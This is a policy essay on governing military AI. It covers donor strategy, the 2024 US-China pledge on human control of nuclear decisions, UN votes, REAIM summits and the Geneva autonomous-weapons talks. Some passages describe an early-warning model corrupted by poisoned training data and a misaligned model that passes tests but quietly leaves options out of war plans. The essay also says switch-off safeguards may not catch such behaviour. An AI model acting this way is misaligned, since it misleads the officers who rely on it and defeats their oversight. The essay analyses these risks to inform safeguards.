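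Bogosian would have preferred AI researchers to work with armed forces, arguing that machines built to kill would face the strictest safety requirements. The Pentagon's interest in a version of ChatGPT that rarely refuses requests is some evidence against that prediction. Bogosian disclosed having just started a research proposal for the US Army, but said these opinions predated it.

### What Founders Pledge recommended

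In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), written for donors at Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl agreed with Aguirre that military AI deserved more money but shared Bogosian's doubts about a ban.

Ruhl advised donors to focus on the neglected strategic risks, including the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability. Ruhl also advised them to concentrate on the countries most likely to build and use the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two governments, even if that leaves out most of the world. A treaty without the main military powers would restrain few of the systems Ruhl was worried about, even if a hundred other countries joined.

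In practice this meant research and confidence-building measures, which Founders Pledge says have a track record with militarily useful technology. One idea was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Founders Pledge also recommended a lab at the University of California to do some of the work. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* says the lab would study confidence-building measures and AI in nuclear command and control.

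Aguirre would have expected little from this, since the 2020 post argued that an international agreement could substantially reduce the dangers of autonomous weapons but that lesser measures were unlikely to. In terms of the previous section's worked example, Ruhl was relying on a higher chance of adoption and Aguirre on removing a larger fraction of the risk. Events since 2022 favor Ruhl on adoption, because the US and China agreed on a joint statement on nuclear weapons while the treaty talks made little progress. They provide little evidence about whether modest measures reduce the risk, which Ruhl's strategy also requires.

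Founders Pledge covered frontier AI separately in its 2024 research, summarized in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*. It advised donors to support resilience to disasters, government expertise, coordination between major players, and technical safety research, and recommended four organizations to cover these areas: FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It did not rank these organizations against the military work, so donors still have to decide how to split their money between the two.

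In 2026 Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's head of research, revisited Ruhl's military report in *What happens when war gets automated?*. The report had cited a forecast from the website Metaculus of the chance that an autonomous weapon would be used in an assassination by 2025. None was, though Lerner says it came close, citing Ukraine's drones and early reports of one that locks onto a soldier's face and fires. The report had also cited Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death. Lerner puts the cost for Ukraine's drones at around $1,000, but doesn't say how many of them choose their own targets.

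The prediction that matters most for loss of control is that reliance on AI would make battlefield decisions catastrophically fast. Lerner is more tentative about this one, but thinks it may already have come true in the US military's actions in Iran. The essay also mentions a Metaculus forecast of a 75% probability that autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035.

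Most of this is about whether the danger has grown. A donor would also want to know whether Ruhl's advice worked, and Lerner's main evidence on that is one success, the nuclear statement.

### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Lerner writes that Founders Pledge is proud to have funded the US–China AI dialogues that "preceded" the agreement. Literally, "preceded" refers only to timing, but Lerner also calls the commitment the product of years of patient work, in a passage about why such dialogues deserve funding. Most readers will conclude that the dialogues helped bring it about.

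Founders Pledge did pay for relevant meetings. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* explains why it supports such unofficial talks, where academics and retired officials meet and then brief their governments. The paper lists $100,000 for a US–China AI dialogue organized by the Brookings Institution, €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks, and $200,000 for talks on nuclear weapons. The Brookings talks, held with Tsinghua University in Beijing, seem closest to the subject of the statement. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* says they were about military AI systems, and they helped both sides agree on what terms like "autonomy" mean.

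So the talks could plausibly have influenced the statement. Showing that they did would require evidence such as an official who remembers getting the idea from a participant, or a draft from the talks with similar wording. Lerner offers neither. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the organizers promised to support both governments, but that promise is weak evidence that they did.

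Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. China distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreement would expose a difference between Russia and China. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but gives them no credit for the statement, and insists that they cannot replace talks between governments. Officials have reasons to credit their own work, but if the unofficial talks had been decisive, one might expect Sullivan to say so in an article that praises them.

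The governments might also have reached the same agreement without the dialogues. A year earlier, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and that experts thought this could be a key point of agreement. Earlier unofficial talks may have helped bring this about, or both governments may have found the idea easy to support.

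Founders Pledge has been more careful about older cases. Its report on unofficial diplomacy warns that self-promotion makes success stories hard to evaluate. It describes how Henry Kissinger learned in 1967, through the Pugwash conferences of scientists, that the Soviet Union feared a friendship between the US and China. Kissinger later helped bring one about, but Founders Pledge does not credit Pugwash, because he might well have had the idea anyway.

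There is better evidence that Pugwash influenced the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests. Two senior American officials credited it with a breakthrough, a proposal to use sealed earthquake detectors to tell secret tests from natural tremors. The final treaty didn't use the detectors, but the proposal helped move stalled talks along. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for the 2024 statement.

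Founders Pledge's claim to have kept some of the talks going is much more plausible than the claim that they produced an agreement between two presidents. According to its *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, the only US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues was close to collapse for lack of money when a $200,000 grant allowed it to resume.

A small contribution could still have been worth the money. Suppose, for illustration, that the $100,000 for the Brookings talks raised the chance of the statement by one percentage point. Founders Pledge would then have paid the equivalent of $10 million for a statement, or $100 million if the increase was only a tenth of a point. Whether either price was worth paying depends on what the statement changed, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement.

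## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

In a 2024 statement, the US and China both said that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The statement can have reduced the danger only if either government might otherwise have let a machine decide. But AI can also affect every stage that leads up to the decision.

### From warning to launch

Suppose a satellite detects heat that may come from a missile. Early-warning software has to classify the source as a missile, a fire or reflected sunlight, and AI might do this faster than older programs. Staff then combine the signal with radar tracks and intelligence reports (data fusion). AI could estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Advisers give the leader an assessment and a list of options, both of which AI could draft. If the leader orders a strike, communications systems carry the order and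 officers check that it is genuine. AI could route the message around damaged links or check for forgeries. Finally, crews release the weapons, a step that could also be automated.

The table compares the US–China wording with an earlier promise by the United States, Britain and France. It gives a plain reading of each text because the governments haven't published official interpretations.

| Step | What AI might do | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | "Informing and executing" decisions (2022) |
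|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify a signal as an attack | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Data fusion | Build a single picture of the attack | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Advice to leaders | Recommend a response | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Decision | Choose to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Communications | Carry and check the order | Not covered | Covered if critical to carrying out the decision |
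| Release | Fire the weapons | Covered only if no human had decided to use them | Covered |

Even when applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, "human control" can mean different things. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines a human as "in the loop" if a weapon can't engage a target without that person's authorization. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it doesn't need their approval. The US–China statement uses neither term. A system that launched unless an officer stopped it would violate the spirit of the statement, but a government could argue that it complied with the wording.

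Flawed AI advice is the larger gap in these pledges. Mennesson and Harjani, in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that developers have little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command and control. A system might do well in simulations and then mistake something harmless for an attack. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and this might go unnoticed until a crisis. Automation bias adds to the danger because a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's.

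Better software could therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises a false alarm once every 20 years and that leaders would launch in response to one false alarm in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken launch is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000 a year. Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms to one every 200 years, but leaders trust the system so much more that they would launch in response to one in 50. The chance becomes 0.005 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The risk doubles even though there are a tenth as many false alarms and a human still makes every launch decision.

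If leaders became only five times as likely to act on a false alarm, the danger would halve. Governments therefore have a reasonable case for using AI in early warning, and a pledge banning it there might do harm. The danger depends on how much people rely on the system, which a promise that humans will make the final decision doesn't address.

### What governments have promised

Britain made the first pledge in June 2022, promising in its defense AI strategy that, whatever AI its strategic systems used, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". That August, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Their promise appeared in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes only those three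 countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The United States repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October, pledging to keep "a human 'in the loop'" for the president's decisions.

The US commitment didn't mention AI advisers, but it did use the word "informing", and a warning or a recommendation informs a decision. However, nobody has agreed what a human has to do to stay in the loop when a model writes the briefing. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

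In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three countries' promise, as *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reported. China agreed to something narrower that November. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". The statement left out the earlier promise's words "informing and executing". The United States had already promised more than this, so any change the statement made was to China's position.

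Congress put similar language into law weeks later in the annual defense bill, which it passed on December 18, 2024 (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024, *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*). Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including checks on messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

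The advocacy group Encode, in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, wrote that the measure keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". That description is generous, because the section's "should not" is weaker than a ban, and the section protects how a president's decision is carried out without mentioning the advice behind it. Congress also endorsed AI for early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning, most of which the US–China statement does not cover.

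Congress may pass a binding ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

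Other governments have made their own promises. China wrote in November 2025 that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. In a 2026 report to NPT members, Russia said human judgment plays "a decisive role". The Trump administration also maintained the broader American promise, telling NPT members in May that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea are missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

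### The UN vote

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, resolution 80/23, on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Despite the many existing pledges, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than the US–China statement. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and lists distorted decisions, shorter response times and misleading AI outputs as dangers. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "operationalizing" human control and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry them out.

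In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France spoke for all three Western countries. It objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. Russia called a General Assembly discussion premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not first discussed the issue among themselves. RSIS describes China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out AI risks beyond command and control and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

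The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It was blunter about that vote, saying in its *Explanation of vote* that it would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". Some of the opposition to the nuclear resolution may therefore have been an objection to the UN as the venue. But the resolution also called on the nuclear powers to explain how human control works in their most secret systems, which none of their own promises had required.

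The 2026 NPT review conference could have given the principle more authority, since all five recognized nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, had thought the concerns raised by the UN resolution could gain support there. But the conference ended in May without agreeing on an outcome document. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles and still couldn't get consensus. The failure reflects how bad nuclear diplomacy has become more than any particular hostility to rules on AI, though the result is much the same for someone deciding where to work.

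### How much the pledges are worth

Leaders can easily promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions because they don't want to hand those decisions to a machine. Perry World House calls autonomous launch a scenario that governments find "relatively easy to disavow". This makes governments more likely to adopt a pledge, but it also means that the pledge mostly commits them to something they intended to do anyway.

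An important exception could be a government that does not want automatic nuclear retaliation today but comes to want it as missiles get faster or its rival's arsenal grows. Such a government might fear a surprise attack on its leaders and want to ensure that killing them would gain the attacker nothing. An earlier pledge would give officials who oppose the change a commitment to cite, and would make the change more embarrassing if it became known. But governments can hide how these systems work, so I would not expect the pledge to hold for long against a strong military reason to break it.

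Supporters also value the pledges as a first step. RSIS argues that resolution 80/23 created a platform where states can gradually develop norms and confidence-building measures, starting with the Assembly's 2026 session. Ariga thinks even modest measures on nuclear AI could improve stability, because AI in command and control makes small miscalculations more dangerous. Perry World House sees more room for cooperation on this issue than on other nuclear or AI issues, and says armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough that an agreement reached now could matter for years.

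There is decent evidence that the norm has spread. Three governments made the promise together in 2022, and seven now have some version of it. The General Assembly cited the US–China statement when it urged others to make similar declarations. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that Xi's government again endorsed human control of AI after he met Trump in September 2026. There is much weaker evidence that the norm leads to anything more demanding. Two years after the statement, the major nuclear powers still aren't discussing how to put the principle into practice.

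Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the loss-of-control risk from military AI is nuclear, that a tenth of that nuclear risk comes from machines launching without a human decision, and that a pledge would prevent a tenth of those launches. The pledge would then remove 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.3%, of the military risk, compared with the 10% assumed for the military rule in the earlier example. Even if every state kept the pledge, a policy team would have to raise its chance of adoption by 33 percentage points to reduce risk as much as a two-point increase did for the military rule.

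A rule about AI advice could reduce the risk far more. If it prevented a fifth of the remaining nuclear risk, it would remove 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 5.4%, of the military risk. Even with just a 50% chance that states would comply, a team would need to raise the rule's chance of adoption by only about four percentage points to match the earlier rule. Different guesses would change these figures a lot, but the rule about advice would still be the better target unless autonomous launches were a large part of the danger or the rule were almost impossible to get adopted.

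Someone who wants to work on nuclear AI should therefore probably spend little time collecting more signatures for the 2024 wording and more time working out what "informing" should require. A government might insist that two warning systems never depend on the same model, or that officers see the raw sensor data alongside the model's conclusion. The United States could adopt either rule without waiting for China or Russia, and doing so would be in its own interest, since a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war by mistake.

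## The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the UN autonomous-weapons talks

Governments have also tried to agree on rules for military AI outside the nuclear field. The United States wrote the Political Declaration and asked other states to endorse it. REAIM's hosts draft a new document for each summit, and any state can endorse it. Neither the Declaration nor the summit documents are binding. The UN talks in Geneva could produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but any one of 128 states can block it.

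### The Political Declaration

The US government launched the declaration at the first REAIM summit in February 2023 and published the final version that November. Endorsing states promise to follow ten measures. Their armed forces should review the AI systems they develop or buy for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and keep testing all systems throughout their working lives. They should also train the people who use AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The measure most relevant to loss of control is to build safeguards that detect unintended behavior and let operators switch off a system that shows it.

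Each state judges for itself whether it is following these measures, and there are no inspections or penalties. The first version of the declaration also called for human control of nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States, but the final version dropped this.

Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, most of them American allies or partners, but Russia and China had not. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the participants held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The endorsements still exist on paper, but the process depended on one government, so an election in which military AI was hardly an issue was enough to stop the working groups and any effort to support them.

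### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, so it depends less on Washington. Officials, companies, academics and campaigners attend the summits, and ministers finalize a document that governments can endorse at the summit or later. The figures below come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and the host's own list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

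| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending at the close; 40 by late February; 45 on the host's later, undated list | No | No |

China's endorsement in 2023 is easy to miss, because Waldersee's report treats the first two summits together and leaves China out of both.

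The Blueprint listed 20 actions, but Just Security found that it gave little detail on how to carry them out. The organizers wanted the 2026 Pathways document to fix that. In the meantime, an expert commission mandated by the Dutch government made five core recommendations. RSIS finds two of them in the Pathways document: grounding military AI in ethics and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible for AI systems throughout their use. The document leaves out the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. It does ask governments to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets them withhold almost anything.

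A Just Security article published days before the A Coruña summit described the limited American role as part of a wider policy change. A US military AI strategy from January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The US vote against the UN resolution on military AI was part of the same change.

In 2024, China objected mainly to wording about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later it accepted human control over such decisions in its joint statement with the United States, so it may have objected to the forum or the exact wording more than to the principle. The 2026 document doesn't mention human control of nuclear decisions, but China still didn't endorse it, and neither RSIS nor Waldersee reports why.

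Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear being bound by them when their adversaries are not. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and had lost momentum.

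Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. For someone choosing where to work, this is the most worrying explanation, because a vague document is unlikely to change what an army does. But American policy, transatlantic relations and the document itself all changed between 2024 and 2026, so it is unclear how much of the drop in endorsements was due to the extra detail.

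The host's list is still a useful guide to who might act. It includes three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan), as well as Ukraine, Turkey and South Korea. India, Israel and Russia are missing, as are Poland and the Baltic states. Ukraine's presence suggests that a threat from Russia alone doesn't keep a country from endorsing.

Much of the work after a summit happens in smaller meetings. UNIDIR (2026) ran regional consultations in 2025 and published a report on national policies, including what buyers of military AI want tested before buying it. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for companies, with Microsoft among the collaborators. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, whose 2025 resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. The A Coruña summit ended without any sign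 of who might host a fourth summit.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons regulates particular weapons through five protocols. Campaigners want another on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore discuss what the rules should be without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

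The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as delegations argued over it. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. It also records the group's understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", which means a state that dislikes one paragraph can hold up all the others.

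The experts adopted a final report on September 4, 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to diplomats, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the group had agreed on a description of the weapons, on the need for human judgment and control, and on measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. People should also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This matters for loss of control because officers can hardly restrain a weapon whose behavior they can't anticipate.

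Austria welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. The United States and Russia were responsible for much of this weakening, according to Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

Most states wanted to go further, though how many depends on the question. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) counts the votes for a General Assembly resolution in October. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) gives the campaign Stop Killer Robots' figure for supporters of a binding instrument. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, estimates how many backed binding rules within a short time. Automated Decision Research's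 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks support for negotiating from the experts' draft.

| What states supported | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A General Assembly resolution, October 2026 | 163 | Løvold |
| A legally binding instrument | 130 | Edwards |
| Binding rules within a short time | About 100 | The Express Tribune |
| Negotiations based on the experts' draft | More than 70 | Automated Decision Research |
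| A one-year deadline for a protocol | About a dozen | Løvold |

The convention has only 128 members, and some of them oppose a treaty, so the 130 states the campaign counts must include some that have no say in Geneva. Support also shrinks as the request becomes more specific. The 163 votes show broad goodwill, but they poorly predict how many governments would accept a particular rule.

### The decision of November 21

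The members' review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested 30 days over two years. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal meetings being cancelled. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In closed sessions on Friday and into Saturday, the majority gave way repeatedly. It offered a "framework protocol", then an instrument that was presumed to become a protocol, and then simply an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. The draft still mentioned negotiating "prohibitions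 and restrictions" at about 2 a.m., but by 3:30 both that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone.

After 13 years of discussion, states therefore agreed to start developing rules and gave themselves two years, until 2028. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that favors new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing" but could have been much worse.

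Russia had said in September that existing international law already covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also saw military and humanitarian advantages in the weapons. The United States also opposed binding rules, and an Associated Press report from Geneva attributes both countries' resistance to their wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. China was more accommodating in September. It supported further development of rules within the convention, provided that everyone agreed on the next step. As long as Russia is willing to object, China can take that position with little risk of having to accept new rules.

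The earlier judgment that another team in Geneva needs influence in Moscow was, if anything, too optimistic. Even if the team persuaded Russia, it would still face the United States and Israel, which also opposed binding rules.

Supporters could instead take the talks outside the convention. Just Security notes that the General Assembly doesn't need consensus to adopt a binding text, and it predicted before the conference that a weak result would bring loud calls to move the talks there. It also said states were unlikely to support a second formal process on military AI in general, so REAIM's broader agenda might have to wait or merge with the weapons talks.

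A treaty adopted that way would bind only the states that joined. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines took a similar route in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban still changed what many armies buy and use, but ThePrint reports that several European countries recently withdrew from it because of the Russian threat. Members of an autonomous-weapons treaty would face the same pressure to withdraw, probably sooner, since Ukraine and Russia are already using such weapons.

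### Influence without the major powers

Supporters of these efforts can point to existing forums and dozens of governments willing to act. Those governments also buy weapons, and their contracts can require suppliers to hand over test results, allow audits and report failures. Courts can enforce these terms. If enough countries set the same requirements, a company might find it easier to build one product that meets them than a separate version for each customer. American forces might then get better-tested systems even if the US government had not endorsed any of these efforts.

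Ariga would start with Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and other AI supplies. The Netherlands makes advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan and South Korea are strong in materials processing and chip design. Ariga proposes that members make access to shared computing power and joint projects conditional on common rules for testing, documentation and incident reports.

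The weakness of this plan is that the allies also depend on the United States. Ariga compares military AI to the F-35 fighter, whose foreign buyers rely on American software and data to keep it flying. Allies that adopt American AI could likewise depend on systems that haven't passed the checks they publicly support. The Dutch government relies on the United States for its defense, so it seems unlikely to restrict chipmaking equipment over a disagreement about test procedures. European governments could more easily require these checks in contracts with their own suppliers.

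Changes inside armed forces would be the best evidence that the texts matter. For example, an army might delay buying a drone until it had tested it further, or give an officer the authority to shut a system down, and cite REAIM or the Political Declaration as the reason. RSIS, Just Security and UNIDIR describe efforts to put the principles into practice, but none of them names an armed force that changed a program or procedure because of these texts. Such changes may have happened without publicity, since ministries rarely explain why they revise their testing procedures.

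A national policy that matches the texts is weak evidence of their influence, because the policy may have come first. The Pentagon's and NATO's ethical principles, for example, predate both the Political Declaration and REAIM. The Declaration may still have spread American practice to other countries.

There is better evidence that the texts failed to restrain the United States. According to Ariga, the January 2026 strategy directs the US military to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and treats "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. This is hard to reconcile with the careful testing the United States had urged on other countries. It changed course without having to withdraw from any agreement or justify the change to anyone.

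The absence of the main military powers also limits what a text could achieve, even if every participating country complied fully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States, Russia and China account for 70% of the loss-of-control risk from military AI. If the military rule in the earlier example applied only to other countries, it would remove 3% of the military risk instead of 10%. A team would then have to raise the rule's chance of adoption by almost seven percentage points to do as much good as the original two-point increase.

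Helping one government carry out what it has already endorsed could be a better use of the time. Suppose a country accounts for 5% of the military risk, and a policy team raises the chance that it introduces and follows a serious testing rule by 20 percentage points. If the rule removes a tenth of that country's risk, the team removes one part in 1,000 of the military risk (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1). The rule in the worked example removed the same amount (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, where 0.5 is the chance that states would comply). For a country with only 1% of the risk, the team would remove a fifth as much.

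A team would therefore do better in the defense ministry of a country that builds or uses many autonomous systems than at another summit. Britain, France, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine are plausible candidates from the host's list. Ukraine would learn fastest whether a safeguard works, because it could try one in combat within weeks. But it also has the least time for extra testing, so a team there would probably have to show that the safeguard made Ukraine's drones more reliable.

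## Whether military AI rules address misalignment

Testing can expose a malfunction, but a misaligned model, one that has learned the wrong aim, may still do well in every exercise. The main military texts are worded broadly enough to cover both kinds of failure, but none requires anyone to look for misalignment.

### What the texts require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is the most detailed of these texts and the only one that specifies which officials must approve a system. As of March 2026, the latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), so a revision was due by early September. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could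 shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment over the use of force.

The table sorts the requirements by purpose. The directive's requirements come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and the Political Declaration's come from AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023).

| Purpose | Political Declaration | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | NATO principles (2021) | REAIM documents |
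|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Steps such as legal reviews | Legal reviews before development and before fielding | Compliance with national and international law | Compliance with international law |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses; testing throughout a system's life | Realistic testing, including for "unanticipated emergent behavior" | Well-defined uses; testing throughout a system's life | Testing and monitoring, in general terms |
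| Human judgment | Training against automation bias; oversight by senior officials | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Human responsibility; appropriate judgment and care | Human involvement and responsibility |
| Detecting and stopping unintended behavior | Ability to detect unintended consequences and switch systems off | The same, plus weapons that stop or ask an operator if they can't stay within set limits | Ability to detect unintended consequences and switch systems off | Safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences |

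A legal review is unlikely to catch a misaligned model, because lawyers assess the weapon as its developers describe it. The Pentagon's new policy requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models in contracts, the Arms Control Association reports, but a model could pursue the wrong aim even when its use is lawful.

The reliability rules fit frontier models badly. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the less clearly a military defines a system's use, the more likely the system is to do something nobody intended. Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon. But armed forces buy general-purpose models because they can use them for many things, from drafting memos to analyzing intelligence. A strict reading of the rules would keep such models out of much military work,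 and the Pentagon clearly doesn't read them that way.

The power to switch a system off is the most relevant safeguard, since "unintended behavior" could include misalignment, but someone has to notice the behavior first. Steene and Jenks cite, as an example of a good safeguard, the automatic systems that monitor space rockets and can destroy one faster than a person could. These systems work because engineers know where the rocket should be. Officers have no comparable standard for checking a war plan drafted by a model. If the model leaves out a good option because of something it learned in training, the plan may still look complete.

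Three of the four texts describe this safeguard in nearly the same words. In 2020 the Pentagon's ethical principles called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and NATO and the Political Declaration later adopted similar language. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that several groups of experts independently judged the safeguard sufficient, but it suggests that better US wording could spread to allies.

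The directive gives testers the strongest grounds to look for misalignment. Its definition of failure includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended", although its examples are mostly malfunctions, human errors and enemy interference. Testers could also cite its clause on emergent behavior. Before a new type of autonomous weapon enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. With a large neural network, reprogramming usually means more training, which may remove only the behavior that testers happened to see.

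However, the directive covers only weapons, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Most military use of frontier models therefore falls outside it. The Political Declaration covers these uses, including payroll, but nobody enforces it. Under the directive, a new radar-homing drone needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy defense secretary waives this for urgent military need. The directive requires neither review for a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

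Trump's memorandum comes closer to addressing misalignment than any of the four texts. It requires all national-security AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives", which is close to a definition of alignment. It also ordered research on steerability and set an early October deadline for standard testing methods. But the hard part of alignment is confirming that a model learned the intended objectives, and engineers can shape a model's objectives without being able to confirm this.

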